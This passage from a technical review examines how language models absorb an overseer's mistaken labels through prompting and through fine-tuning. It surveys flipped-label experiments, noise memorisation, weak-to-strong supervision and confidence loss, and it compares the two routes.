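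*Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) repeated the test with a total of 16 demonstrations and again found larger models easier to sway, in both base and chat versions. But parameter count is only part of the explanation, since the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 never fell clearly below guessing. Wei and colleagues grouped it with the small models because it behaved like them. Kossen and colleagues also dispute the claim that small models ignore flipped labels. In their longer prompts, models with as few as 7 billion parameters learned the reversed mapping well enough to beat guessing on some tasks.

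Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow written instructions, also affects how a model responds to flipped labels. When every label was flipped, the accuracy of Google's PaLM fell as low as 31 percent, while that of its instruction-tuned version, Flan-PaLM, did not fall below chance. Yet Flan-PaLM was better than PaLM at learning arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar". Instruction tuning had improved its ability to learn a mapping, but had increased its reliance on the ordinary meanings of words even more.

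Further training can undo this. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) describes fine-tuning models on tasks whose labels are arbitrary symbols. The tuned models followed flipped labels about as well as base models or better, even though the training included no flipped labels. An overseer who chooses a model because it learns well from examples may therefore get one that copies consistent mistakes more faithfully.

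### The semantic anchors study

*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) argues that small models cannot adopt flipped labels at all. The study tests eight open models, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, on eight classification tasks, using up to eight demonstrations. The table shows six of the models' accuracy against the true labels on SST-2, the film-review dataset.

| Model | No demonstrations | 8 correct | 1 flipped | 2 flipped | 4 flipped | 8 flipped |
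|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 90.5 | 91.9 | 78.5 | 83.4 | 66.4 | 37.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 90.4 | 92.5 | 86.6 | 76.4 | 68.6 | 47.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 78.3 | 64.7 | 52.1 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 48.9 | 84.2 | 84.0 | 79.2 | 73.5 | 66.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 94.1 | 90.7 | 87.0 | 87.9 | 84.8 | 81.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 89.6 | 93.1 | 90.1 | 85.0 | 73.0 | 63.0 |

Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 92.5 percent with eight correct examples and 47.4 percent with eight flipped ones, so the flipped labels affected it. The paper's claim that the model could not adopt the new mapping is based on a measure called the *semantic override rate*, which was exactly zero for every model and task.

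The override rate under flipped labels has to be zero, because a prediction counts as an override only if it matches both the true label and the flipped label. For a favourable review, the true label is POS and the flipped label is NEG, so the model would have to answer both at once. A model would therefore score zero whether it followed the flipped examples perfectly or ignored them.

Krishna Kumar also reports a more useful measure, the share of answers that match the flipped mapping. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on SST-2, that share was 52.6 percent, so the demonstrations and the model's prior expectations had about equal influence. The base model was 37.4 percent accurate, so 62.6 percent of its answers followed the flipped labels. On hate speech detection, the figure was 65.4 percent. Eight examples were therefore enough to make a model of only 8 billion parameters follow the reversed rule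 more often than the original one on some tasks. The base model was also less accurate than the instruction-tuned version on six of the eight tasks, which fits what Wei and colleagues found with PaLM.

The evidence for semantic anchors is better on tasks with more than two labels. For news topics, the flipped prompts shifted every label one place along a cycle, so world news became sports, sports became business, and so on. With eight such examples, 43.9 percent of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's answers were still correct, 20.8 percent followed the shifted mapping, and 35.3 percent matched neither. The examples disrupted the familiar task without teaching the new one, though the model saw only about two examples per topic.

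Recognition and learning had opposite effects on Gemma 3 1B's accuracy. It scored 48.9 percent with no demonstrations and 84.0 percent with a single wrong one, presumably because the example showed what sort of answer to give. With more flipped examples, accuracy fell to 66.9 percent, still higher than with no demonstrations. Among the three Gemma models, flipped labels hurt the middle-sized one least, so model size does not predict the damage well in this range.

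### What happens with more demonstrations

Gemma's accuracy rises and then falls, as Lin and Lee (2024) predict for biased labels in *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning*. In their mathematical model, pretraining data comes from clusters of similar tasks. Demonstrations can change how likely each cluster is, which amounts to retrieving a known task. They can also move the centre of each cluster towards the examples, which amounts to learning a new task. Retrieval dominates when there are a few examples, and learning dominates when there are many.

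In one experiment, GPT-4 was given examples of a "biased" form of addition, whose answers differed from the ordinary sums in a consistent way. This resembles an overseer who makes the same mistake every time.

| Demonstrations | Error rate, judged by ordinary addition | Error rate, judged by biased addition |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.0% | 100.0% |
| 1 | 36.2% | 98.3% |
| 2 | 33.9% | 95.9% |
| 4 | 49.3% | 60.5% |
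| 8 | 79.3% | 24.4% |
| 16 | 85.1% | 16.8% |

Two biased examples improved GPT-4's ordinary addition, probably because they showed that the task was to add. With 16 examples, it had largely learned the overseer's mistake. GPT-4 could still add, so its accuracy fell because the examples changed how it used that ability. A test with only two examples would have made the biased labels look helpful.

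Lin and Lee also extended Min and colleagues' random-label test to prompts with more than 32 demonstrations. The error rate under random labels eventually began to rise, as they had predicted. Their theory covers linear functions with noise-free labels in the prompt, so its success with language models is encouraging but doesn't show that the models work this way internally.

Retrieval can go wrong even when every example is correct. Lin and Lee gave GPT-3.5 the question "What is the color of apple?" with its Korean translation, followed by "What is the color of banana?" The model should have translated the second question, but it answered in Korean that bananas are yellow. The inputs looked so much like a question-answering task that one correct translation was not enough to make the model translate.

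The number of flipped examples needed to change an answer depends on how quickly evidence accumulates. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct up to 128 demonstrations of unusual behaviour, such as agreeing with statements that a psychopath would agree with. The model's behaviour changed slowly, then quickly, then levelled off. They describe this with the equation

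$$\log(\text{odds of the new behaviour}) = b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

where *N* is the number of demonstrations, *b* sets the starting odds and γ the strength of the evidence. If α is zero, every example counts equally, as in the illustration above. A value between 0 and 1 makes each additional example count for less.

This discount greatly increases the number of flipped examples needed to overturn a strong expectation. In the earlier illustration, with γ equal to the logarithm of 9, setting α to 0.5 raises that number from 4 to 10 at odds of 1000 to 1, and from 7 to 40 at odds of a million to 1.

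Bigelow and colleagues also tested flipped labels on a three-way sentiment task with financial news. The model came to follow the flipped labels, but it needed substantially more examples than it did to adopt a personality. The fitted equation predicted its behaviour on held-out settings well, with a correlation of 0.96. This is useful in practice, but it supports the Bayesian interpretation less than it may seem, because the equation has several adjustable parameters and describes an S-shaped curve that other mechanisms could also produce.

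The flipped-sentiment task comes from Agarwal and colleagues' (2024) work on many-shot in-context learning, which uses dozens to thousands of demonstrations. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, cites that work as evidence that many examples can overcome a model's biases, while Krishna Kumar, also citing it, emphasises that smaller models struggled even with hundreds. Both could be true if larger models need fewer examples. In Bigelow and colleagues' personality tests, Llama 3.1 70B needed only a few demonstrations, while smaller models often needed many more.

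### Where the Bayesian account fails

Kossen and colleagues found that real models stay less confident in a flipped rule than in the correct one, unlike the model in the two-rule illustration, which becomes equally confident in the flipped rule after seeing enough flipped labels. They filled the prompt with as many flipped examples as would fit and measured the models' uncertainty as entropy, which is zero when a model puts all its probability on one label. Accuracy on the flipped mapping often rose well above guessing, but entropy levelled off higher than it did with ordinary labels.

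For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, the gap in entropy was 0.17 on film reviews and 1.00 on news topics. With natural logarithms, complete uncertainty among four topics would be 1.39, so the second gap is large. Telling the model that the labels were flipped helped at first but stopped helping as examples accumulated. Kossen and colleagues conclude that examples in the prompt cannot remove the effect of associations from pretraining. With the discount in Bigelow and colleagues' equation, learning could be so slow that it looks like a plateau, and prompts of limited length can't fully distinguish the two. Neither fits ordinary Bayesian updating with equally weighted examples.

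The order of the examples also affected the models' predictions. Kossen and colleagues gave the models equal numbers of correct and flipped examples in three arrangements: all the correct ones first, all the flipped ones first, or the two alternating. The odds calculation gives the same result for all three, because multiplication does not depend on order. But the models' predictions leaned toward whichever mapping had appeared most recently. So a run of overseer errors just before the question could do more harm than the same errors at the start of the prompt.

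Liu bases a different objection on an experiment in which descriptions of cats and dogs were labelled "foo", "bar", "vex", "nit" and "orb" in no meaningful pattern. Four models put 42 to 67 percent of their probability on those five words and less than 0.2 percent on "dog". Liu argues that a Bayesian learner should treat such varied nonsense as uninformative and fall back on the meaning of the description. But a Bayesian learner could behave the same way as these models, because eight nonsense labels in a row are good evidence that the ninth will be nonsense too. This objection is therefore weaker than the one based on the order effect.

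### When the prior is the mistake

The same mechanism can help when the overseer is right and the model's expectations are wrong. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested models that take both images and text. Such a model often answers two when asked how many legs are visible in a picture of a three-legged peacock. The demonstrations were correctly labelled pictures, some ordinary and some altered, such as a dog with five legs.

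With 16 demonstrations, the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL improved by 27.2 points on altered pictures and by only 2.9 on ordinary ones. The 32-billion-parameter version gained 15.1 points on altered pictures and lost 1.6 on ordinary ones. If the examples had mainly taught the answer format, scores should have risen on both kinds of picture. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions showed smaller and less selective gains, and the 8-billion model got worse at judging which way an object faced in altered pictures. The larger models could evidently already detect the third leg, and the examples got them to report it.

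Demonstrations still have trouble reversing some text tasks. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) tested a flipped version of Navigate, a task in which a model reads a series of steps and decides whether they lead back to the starting point. The required answer was "No" when they did and "Yes" when they did not. Models that were only prompted struggled severely to follow the flipped labels, while fine-tuned models did much better. Following them is useful when someone wants a new convention but harmful when the labels are an overseer's mistakes.

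## How far does fine-tuning absorb an overseer's mistakes?

Fine-tuning rewards a model for matching its overseer's labels, whether or not they are correct. With enough training, the model will learn any mistake it can predict from the input, but it can only memorise errors without a pattern one at a time. Studies of wrong training data report anything from no harm to severe harm, largely because they tested different kinds of error and graded the results differently.

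### What the loss rewards

Take one kind of statement, such as popular misconceptions. Let *q* be the share of its labels that are correct, and *p* the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. The average cross-entropy loss is

$$L(p) = -q \ln p - (1-q) \ln (1-p)$$

and its slope is

$$\frac{dL}{dp} = \frac{p-q}{p(1-p)}$$

The loss falls as *p* increases toward *q* and rises once *p* passes it, so the loss is lowest at *p* = *q*. With unlimited examples, training moves the model's probabilities to the overseer's label frequencies.

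The table applies this to the overseer who gets 30 of 100 statements wrong. The errors fall on random statements in version A and on exactly the 30 misconceptions in version B.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the true answer, ordinary statements | 70% | 100% |
| Probability of the true answer, misconceptions | 70% | 0% |
| Lowest possible average loss | 0.61 | 0 |
| Accuracy when the model gives its more probable answer | 100% | 70% |

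The model in version A is less confident than it should be, but it still gives the true answer the highest probability every time. The model in version B has learned the misconceptions, but the training loss doesn't reveal this because it is lower than in version A.

A sharp threshold separates these two cases. Suppose the overseer makes 30 errors in total, getting 60 percent of misconceptions wrong and the rest of the errors on ordinary statements. The model will then give the popular answer to every misconception, although the overseer got 40 percent of them right. If the overseer instead gets 40 percent of misconceptions wrong, still with 30 errors in total, the model gets everything right.

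When the overseer is itself a model, its errors are rarely random in this sense. It gives the same output for the same text, so a flexible enough student could learn to predict all of its mistakes. Burns and colleagues therefore expect a student trained on unlimited data to imitate the overseer perfectly, with a performance gap recovered (PGR) of zero.

### Memorising individual labels

Real training sets usually contain each statement only once. If the only label on "Bats are blind" is a random error, no correct label offsets it, and the model can lower its loss by memorising the error. Large networks can memorise a whole dataset of random labels. But *ChronoSelect* (2025), a paper on training with noisy labels, describes earlier work in which networks learned simple, general patterns first and fitted the wrong labels later.

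*An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) measured when small networks memorise wrong labels. After five epochs (passes through the data), a network trained with 40 percent wrong labels gave the correct answer for 95.7 percent of the mislabelled examples. Memorisation began at around epochs 10 to 12, and by epoch 200 the networks had memorised at least 96 percent of the wrong labels. Accuracy on new examples peaked between epochs 3 and 6 and then declined.

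A model can memorise wrong answers and still learn the general rule. *Reason to Rote* (2025) trained language models on sums that included false ones, such as 3012 + 2473 = 7143. By step 4,000 the models gave the correct total for nearly all the mislabelled sums, though they had never seen those totals in training. They later memorised the false totals but still finished with near-perfect accuracy on new sums. A user would therefore see the overseer's error only when asking about one of the mislabelled sums.

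Stopping early is therefore a natural defence against random errors. Another is to discard examples whose loss stays high, since wrong labels should be harder for the model to fit. Both defences rely on the model learning correct labels before wrong ones, but this order can reverse. In the arithmetic experiments of *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026), networks fitted the wrong labels first. Each training step there used the entire dataset, whereas fine-tuning normally uses small batches, so the result may not carry over. Version B's errors are a more serious problem because a misconception is itself a simple pattern. A filter based on loss could keep the wrong labels because they are easy to learn.

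### The pull of pretraining

A pretrained model does not start from nothing, and its existing knowledge can delay the damage. To see how, write the model's belief as *z*, the log-odds of the true answer. The slope of the loss with respect to *z* is simply *p* − *q*, so each training step changes *z* by

$$\Delta z = -\eta \, (p - q)$$

Suppose one adjustable number sets *z* for all misconceptions, the learning rate η is 0.1, and the model starts 90 percent confident in the truth. In version B, *q* is zero for misconceptions, and the popular answer overtakes the true one after about 31 steps. If the model starts at 99 percent, this takes about 56 steps. In version A, confidence in the truth falls from 90 percent and levels off at 70 percent, however long training lasts.

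Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, analyse a more elaborate version of this race. In their mathematical model, pretraining places the student's weights fairly close to the correct ones, and the supervisor's labels then pull them slightly off target. In slightly simplified form, their bound on the squared distance from the correct weights is

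$$\text{error} \le w D_0 + (1-w)\left(\frac{7\delta G}{\mu} + \frac{2\phi^2}{\mu^2}\right)$$

Here *D*₀ reflects the starting distance, and *w* shrinks from 1 towards 0 as training continues. The terms in brackets are the floor that training approaches. One comes from the randomness of individual training steps, and the other from φ, the bias that the supervisor's errors add to the slope of the loss. Doubling φ quadruples that second term. The constant μ measures how strongly the loss pulls the weights towards the right answer.

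The bound levels off, but the results looked worse in longer simulations. Well-initialised students quickly became more accurate than their supervisor, but their accuracy then drifted back towards the supervisor's over 2,000 steps. Poorly initialised students were never more accurate than the supervisor.

Yao and colleagues also tested 154 checkpoints saved during the pretraining of Pythia-6.9B and 317 from OLMo-7B, with 1-billion-parameter models as supervisors. The models judged which chatbot replies were more helpful or harmless. Roughly the first 15 Pythia checkpoints did not outperform their supervisor. Later checkpoints did better until the improvement levelled off. The experiment shows that a model must already have useful knowledge before weak labels can elicit it. Because only a final layer was trained on top of frozen weights, the experiment does not show how long that knowledge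 would last under full fine-tuning.

### Weak models supervising strong ones

The most extensive evidence on full fine-tuning still comes from Burns and colleagues' 2023 experiments with base models from the GPT-4 family. They trained a small model on gold labels for half of a dataset, had it label the other half, and fine-tuned a larger model on those labels. They tested this on 22 language tasks with two possible labels, chess puzzles, and a reward-modelling task, predicting which of two ChatGPT replies people prefer.

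The students' advantage over their supervisors varied widely. On language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap between their supervisors' performance and the performance they reach when trained on correct labels. On chess, students with the smallest supervisors recovered almost none of it. On reward modelling, students usually recovered about 10 percent and almost never more than 20 percent.

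When the student was much larger than its supervisor, accuracy often rose at first and then fell well before the end of the first epoch. The student must have been learning how the supervisor tends to go wrong, as in version B. Memorisation can't easily explain the fall, because the student had not yet seen any example twice.

Burns and colleagues estimated how much training too long hurts performance by using the true labels to choose when to stop. On language tasks, this raised PGR by 15 percentage points compared with training to the end, and by 10 points compared with using the weak labels to choose when to stop. On reward modelling, the gain was about 5 points. They call this "cheating", since an overseer who had the true labels would not need the weak ones. But it shows that the student was more accurate partway through training than at the end, and that agreement with the overseer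 is a poor guide to when to stop.

Larger student models copied fewer of the supervisor's errors, even though they had more capacity to copy them. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models have trouble fitting the errors of smaller models when data is limited. This is less encouraging for human supervisors than for weak models, because human mistakes are common in the student's pretraining text, while a small model's mistakes may not correspond to anything the student learned there. Burns and colleagues list this difference among the main ways their experiment could make the problem look easier than it is.

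### Errors that are easy to copy

Experiments testing this concern used supervisors whose errors were easier or harder to predict. In one, the students were linear probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations, which judged answers to science questions.

| Supervisor | Result for the student |
|---|---|
| A probe that sees only some of the student's features, so the student can reproduce it exactly | Little improvement on the supervisor |
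| Correct labels with random errors, at the same accuracy | Much more accurate than the supervisor |
| A probe that sees 300 features, with random errors added to its labels | About as accurate as the 300-feature probe without the added errors |

The last row combines versions A and B. The student averaged out the random errors but kept the predictable ones.

Burns and colleagues then fine-tuned full models on labels that were equally accurate but had different patterns of error, and the results varied greatly. If the supervisor mislabelled the longest examples, the student soon learned to do the same. With random errors, the student often kept improving throughout training.

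They also made imitation as easy as possible by adding the supervisor's opinion to every question, in the form "I think this is correct. What do you think?" The student only had to repeat that opinion, and average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002. A model that can predict its overseer's judgement from the question alone could imitate the overseer about as easily.

### Letting the student disagree

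Burns and colleagues' main remedy was a *confidence loss*, which trains the student partly on its own answers. The target for each example is a mixture:

$$\text{target} = (1-\alpha) \times \text{weak label} + \alpha \times \text{student's own answer}$$

The weak label is a probability, while the student's own answer is rounded to 0 or 1. Suppose the supervisor gives a true claim a 20 percent chance of being true, but the student leans towards "true". Ordinary fine-tuning pushes the student towards the supervisor's 0.2, and so towards "false". If the student's own answer gets a weight α of 0.75, the target becomes 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 1, or 0.8, so the student can keep its answer.

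Over the first fifth of training, they raised α from zero to 0.75 for the largest students and to 0.5 for the rest. They also set the rounding threshold so that exactly half of each batch counted as "true". This stops the student from giving the same answer to everything, but choosing the threshold requires knowing roughly how common each answer should be.

For the smallest supervisor and largest student, the confidence loss raised median PGR on language tasks from about 25 to nearly 80 percent. The student copied fewer errors, and stopping training based on the true labels helped less. In a few cases, the student agreed with the true labels more often than with the labels it was trained on. For smaller students, the method did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning. It also did little when the question included the supervisor's opinion. PGR there averaged 4.6 percent and varied widely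 between tasks.

The method strengthens what the student already believes, so it works only if those beliefs are mostly right. Simpler precautions helped less. Burns and colleagues saw no significant improvement from stronger weight decay or from LoRA, which limits fine-tuning to small adjustments of the weights. Keeping only the supervisor's most confident labels helped when the labels were about 60 percent accurate, but stopped helping once accuracy reached around 70 to 80 percent.

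Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, apply a similar idea to reinforcement learning on maths problems. The model writes several solutions to each problem and earns a reward for each one whose final answer matches the label. If the label is wrong and the model never produces it, every attempt gets the same reward and the model learns nothing from the problem. A wrong label is more dangerous when the model sometimes produces it, because training then reinforces that answer.

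Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 24.8 on six maths benchmarks before training. After training on 800 problems with labels of the first, wasteful kind, it averaged 44.5 with 10 percent wrong labels, 38.7 with 30 percent and 36.1 with 50 percent. When half the labels were wrong, accuracy on correctly labelled and mislabelled problems rose together at first and later diverged.

Their method replaces a label with the model's most common answer if the model gives that answer increasingly often and has favoured it consistently over time. At 50 percent noise, this raised the score from 36.1 to 44.9. Their theoretical argument assumes that the model initially assigns a higher probability to the correct answer than to the wrong label. This assumption may be reasonable for arbitrary errors in maths, but it is less likely to hold for a misconception that the model and its overseer share.

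### How much wrong data does damage?

*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) reversed a share of the labels at random and tested the fine-tuned models on clean data. The table shows how accurately the models classified the sentiment of reviews.

| Model | No fine-tuning | 0% wrong | 20% wrong | 30% wrong | 40% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 0.1 | 91.3 | 90.7 | 88.8 | 75.5 |
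| Qwen2-0.5B | 70.0 | 94.4 | 90.7 | 81.6 | 57.7 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1.1 | 94.1 | 91.6 | 95.1 | 85.1 |

With 20 percent of labels wrong, the models lost between 0.6 and 3.7 points. With 40 percent wrong, they lost between 9 and 37 points, and Qwen2 was less accurate than before fine-tuning. GPT-2 and Llama had scored near zero before fine-tuning, presumably because they didn't answer in the required form.

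With unlimited data, even a 40 percent rate of random errors would have been harmless, but with limited data, wrong labels can outnumber correct ones by chance. Suppose a model in effect judges each new review by the majority label of nine similar training examples. Wrong labels would be the majority in about 2 percent of such groups at a 20 percent error rate and in about 27 percent at a 40 percent error rate. With 99 similar examples, the figure at a 40 percent error rate would fall to about 2 percent.

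Individual results in this study are not very reliable. On question answering, Llama's score fell from 85.7 with clean data to 52.2 when 30 percent of the answers were wrong, but was 73.9 when 40 percent were wrong. It is still fairly clear that wrong answers hurt performance overall, while typing errors in the inputs did almost no harm by comparison. The paper also cites work in which BERT, an older language model, withstood artificial random noise but lost much more accuracy with realistic errors that depended on the input.

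In *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) conclude, much more alarmingly, that 10 percent incorrect data causes a "dramatic drop" in performance and safety. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o for one epoch on 6,000 examples in coding, finance, health or law, with between 10 and 90 percent of the answers wrong, either obviously or subtly. Another language model then graded answers to about 100 synthetic questions per subject. The table shows how many of the roughly 100 answers the grader rated poor or dangerous after training with obvious errors.

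| Wrong training answers | Coding | Finance | Health | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 50% | 10 | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| 75% | 29 | 57 | 55 | 41 |
| 90% | 49 | 84 | 75 | 90 |

These figures do not support the conclusion. With 10 percent wrong data, bad answers were no more common than before fine-tuning. The damage was small even at 50 percent and rose steeply above that. The paper's results section describes the effects of 10 to 25 percent incorrect data as "insignificant", which contradicts its abstract.

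The number of answers rated "excellent" rather than "good" did fall sharply. In finance, it dropped from 89 before fine-tuning to 16 after fine-tuning on data with 10 percent obvious errors. But Ouyang and colleagues used the original GPT-4o as the "100 percent correct" case instead of fine-tuning it on entirely correct data, so their comparison can't separate the effect of wrong answers from the effect of fine-tuning itself. The training answers may have been shorter or plainer than GPT-4o's usual ones, which could explain the drop. The finance results support that explanation, since the number of excellent answers was about the same with 10, 25 and 50 percent wrong data (16, 14 and 17).

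The threshold near 50 percent resembles the one in the derivation, but the evaluation method may have made it sharper. The models always gave their most probable wording, so a model with a 10 percent chance of giving bad advice might never have given any during the test. When 75 percent of the data was wrong, subtle errors did less damage than obvious ones, though the grader may also have missed more of the subtle errors in the models' answers. This uncertainty matters because an overseer is more likely to make subtle mistakes than obvious ones, such as recommending water for an oil fire.

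At the other extreme, Krishna, Naik and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer*, report that fine-tuning Llama 3.2 3B on deliberately mislabelled Amazon reviews did no more harm to its performance on other tasks than fine-tuning it on correctly labelled ones. The model trained on mislabelled reviews scored 16.8 percent on reviews from the Indian retailer Flipkart, 48.8 on film reviews and 4.0 on maths problems, compared with 15.9, 48.7 and 3.3 for the model trained on correctly labelled reviews.

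The comparison omits accuracy on Amazon reviews, where the absorbed errors would have appeared. Both versions also scored close to chance on film reviews, which have only two labels. Both did worse on all three tasks than the original model, which scored 63.6, 51.5 and 9.8 in the paper's main experiment. Wrong labels could hardly have lowered scores that were already so poor, so the result is weak evidence about whether the model learned them.

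### Good reasoning with a wrong answer

Training on reasoning traces, in which a model works through a problem before giving its answer, provides better evidence that wrong data can be harmless. *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (2025) fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on traces from a 7-billion-parameter one. The student solved 50.3 percent of test problems after training only on traces with wrong answers, compared with 53.5 percent after training only on traces with correct answers. Training a smaller student on traces with wrong answers raised its score from 30.7 to 43.8 percent.

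*Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) likewise found that training on incorrect traces gave nearly the same average results as training on correct ones, in science and coding as well as maths. *Shape of Thought* (2025) found that a stronger model's traces with wrong answers were even better training data than correct solutions written by people. It attributes the difference to style, because text from another model is closer to what the student model would write.

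*Hint Tuning* (2026) reports that removing wrong answers made training worse. A model trained on all 1,000 traces scored 50.0 percent on the AIME 2025 maths exam, compared with 43.3 percent after training on only the 421 correct ones. However, the filtered set was less than half the size and had lost many long attempts at difficult problems. The gap is also only two of the exam's 30 questions.

A wrong final answer makes up very little of what the model learns from a trace. If a trace has 2,000 tokens and the answer takes up five, the other 1,995 can still show how to break down a problem or check a step. When the training target is only a true-or-false label, a wrong label makes the whole target wrong.

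## Which route does better on the same wrong labels?

Prompting often loses less accuracy than fine-tuning when labels are wrong, but its advantage shrinks in larger models and sometimes reverses. Few researchers have tested both methods on the same wrong labels, and most who did also changed something else, such as the number of examples.

### Sixteen examples by both routes

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) made the most direct comparison in *Investigating the Learning Behaviour of In-context Learning*. They gave a model the same 16 labelled examples either in a prompt or as training data. Their six datasets covered film-review sentiment, whether one text implies another, news topics and question types. They replaced between 0 and 100 percent of the labels with wrong ones and ran each experiment with five random seeds. The table shows average macro-F1 for the smallest and largest of their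 three models, which have 774 million and about 6 billion parameters.

| Wrong labels | GPT2-Large, fine-tuned | GPT2-Large, in context | GPT-J, fine-tuned | GPT-J, in context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 47.1 | 37.9 | 44.8 | 47.3 |
| 25% | 39.5 | 36.4 | 41.2 | 42.0 |
| 50% | 35.9 | 32.0 | 36.8 | 36.3 |
| 75% | 32.2 | 29.8 | 30.5 | 30.9 |
| 100% | 28.9 | 29.4 | 25.4 | 29.4 |

Between the first row and the last, GPT2-Large lost 18.2 points when fine-tuned and 8.5 when prompted. GPT-J lost 19.4 and 17.9, so prompting had almost no advantage for that model. The slopes that Wang and colleagues fitted to all five error rates show the same pattern. For GPT2-Large, the slope was 0.174 with fine-tuning and 0.094 with prompting, and for GPT-J it was 0.198 and 0.187.

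The prompted GPT2-Large also had little performance to lose, because it scored barely above chance even with every label correct. It averaged 37.9, while picking labels at random would average 37.5 (about 50 on each of the three two-label datasets and roughly 33, 25 and 17 on the datasets with three, four and six labels). The fine-tuned version was more sensitive to errors but still scored higher until every label was wrong. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* warns against comparing raw sensitivities because the same change in score means different things at different starting points.

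Few overseers are wrong more than half the time, and at realistic error rates, prompting GPT-J had no advantage over fine-tuning it. With a quarter of the labels wrong, GPT-J lost 3.6 points when fine-tuned and 5.3 when prompted. With half wrong, it lost 8.0 when fine-tuned and 11.0 when prompted. Prompting came out ahead overall only because of the last increase in wrong labels, from 75 to 100 percent. The standard deviations around GPT-J's averages range from 8.5 to 14.6 points, so the safest conclusion is that the two methods perform about equally well.

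These averages also combine two opposite results. When the labels went from all correct to all wrong, GPT-J lost 8.9 points with fine-tuning and 16.2 with prompting on the two-label tasks. On the tasks with three or more labels, it lost 30.0 points with fine-tuning and 19.7 with prompting.

One reason may be that "100 percent wrong" means different things on different tasks. With *L* possible labels and an error rate of ε, the correct label appears with probability 1 − ε, and each wrong one with probability ε/(*L* − 1). The labels tell a model nothing when these are equal:

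$$1-\varepsilon = \frac{\varepsilon}{L-1} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \varepsilon = \frac{L-1}{L}$$

That happens at 50 percent for two labels, 75 percent for four and 83 percent for six. Making every label wrong on a two-label task consistently reverses them, and a prompted model can pick up that rule. On a six-label task, it makes the labels close to random, with no simple rule to pick up, though fine-tuning can still memorise them. So prompting compared better with fine-tuning when the errors were scattered than when they were consistent.

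This explanation fits the earlier evidence on flipped labels, but the two-label scores are too low to confirm it. GPT-J scored 47.2 when fine-tuned on correct labels and 54.0 when prompted with them, while guessing would score about 50. Its score of 37.8 when prompted with all labels wrong could mean that it was following the reversed labels or giving the same answer nearly every time.

Wang and colleagues found a clearer difference when the labels were correct but very unevenly distributed, a milder version of the one-sided labels described earlier. In their most extreme two-label condition, about 15 of the 16 examples had the same label. GPT-J scored 34.3 when fine-tuned and 53.5 when prompted. A model that gives one answer to everything scores 33.3 on a balanced two-label test, so fine-tuning taught GPT-J little except to give the common answer. The prompted score had a standard deviation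 of 20.2, so prompting must have failed in some runs too.

### Wrong labels in current models

Wrong labels in a prompt still make larger and newer models perform worse. *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models* (Bodner, 2026) tested commercial models that read a text and return a probability for each option on a list. The prompts included labelled examples similar to that text. When 30 percent of the example pool had plausible but wrong labels, a model called Jev lost 7.0 points, and six models from other vendors lost an average of 12.6. Four of those six did worse than they had with no examples.

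The pattern of errors strongly affected Jev's score. Wrong labels chosen uniformly at random lowered it by 3.9 points instead of 7.0. When the wrong labels all pointed to one rival option, Jev scored 13.8 points lower than when they were spread over several. Deleting the affected examples lowered the score by 13.1 points less than mislabelling them did, so most of the harm came from the wrong labels rather than the loss of good examples.

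Bodner compared these models with small classifiers trained locally, not with fine-tuned versions of the same models. So the results show that prompting is still vulnerable to wrong labels in 2026, but not whether fine-tuning would have done better.

### Five labels from a weaker model

In their study of weak supervision, Burns and colleagues gave a stronger model a prompt containing five examples labelled by a weak model. They did this for seven language tasks and compared the results with fine-tuning the stronger model on the weak model's labels.

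Small students did badly when prompted, but the largest did about as well as with ordinary fine-tuning, or better. Fine-tuning with the confidence loss, which lets a student keep its own confident answers, still generally beat prompting. Wrong labels also hurt prompted students, who did worse with the weak model's labels than with correct ones, and better when the weak model was more accurate.

This is consistent with Wang and colleagues' finding that prompting lost its advantage as models grew, because they measured how far scores fell, whereas Burns and colleagues measured the scores themselves. A larger model can benefit more from a prompt and also be more sensitive to the labels in it. In Wang and colleagues' data, GPT-J prompted with correct labels scored 9.4 points higher than GPT2-Large, but it also lost about twice as much when all the labels were wrong.

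The two routes also received very different amounts of supervision, and five examples may be too few to show how an overseer goes wrong. In version B of the hundred statements, two misconceptions were enough to shift a model towards popular belief. A prompt with 16 statements almost always included at least two, but a prompt with five has only a 47 percent chance of doing so. Prompting may seem resistant to an overseer's mistakes partly because it shows the model fewer of them.

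When the errors are scattered, a short prompt is riskier than a large fine-tuning set. If each label has a 30 percent chance of being wrong, about 16 percent of five-example prompts contain more wrong labels than right ones, compared with under 3 percent of 16-example prompts. A fine-tuning set with thousands of examples would almost never have a wrong majority.

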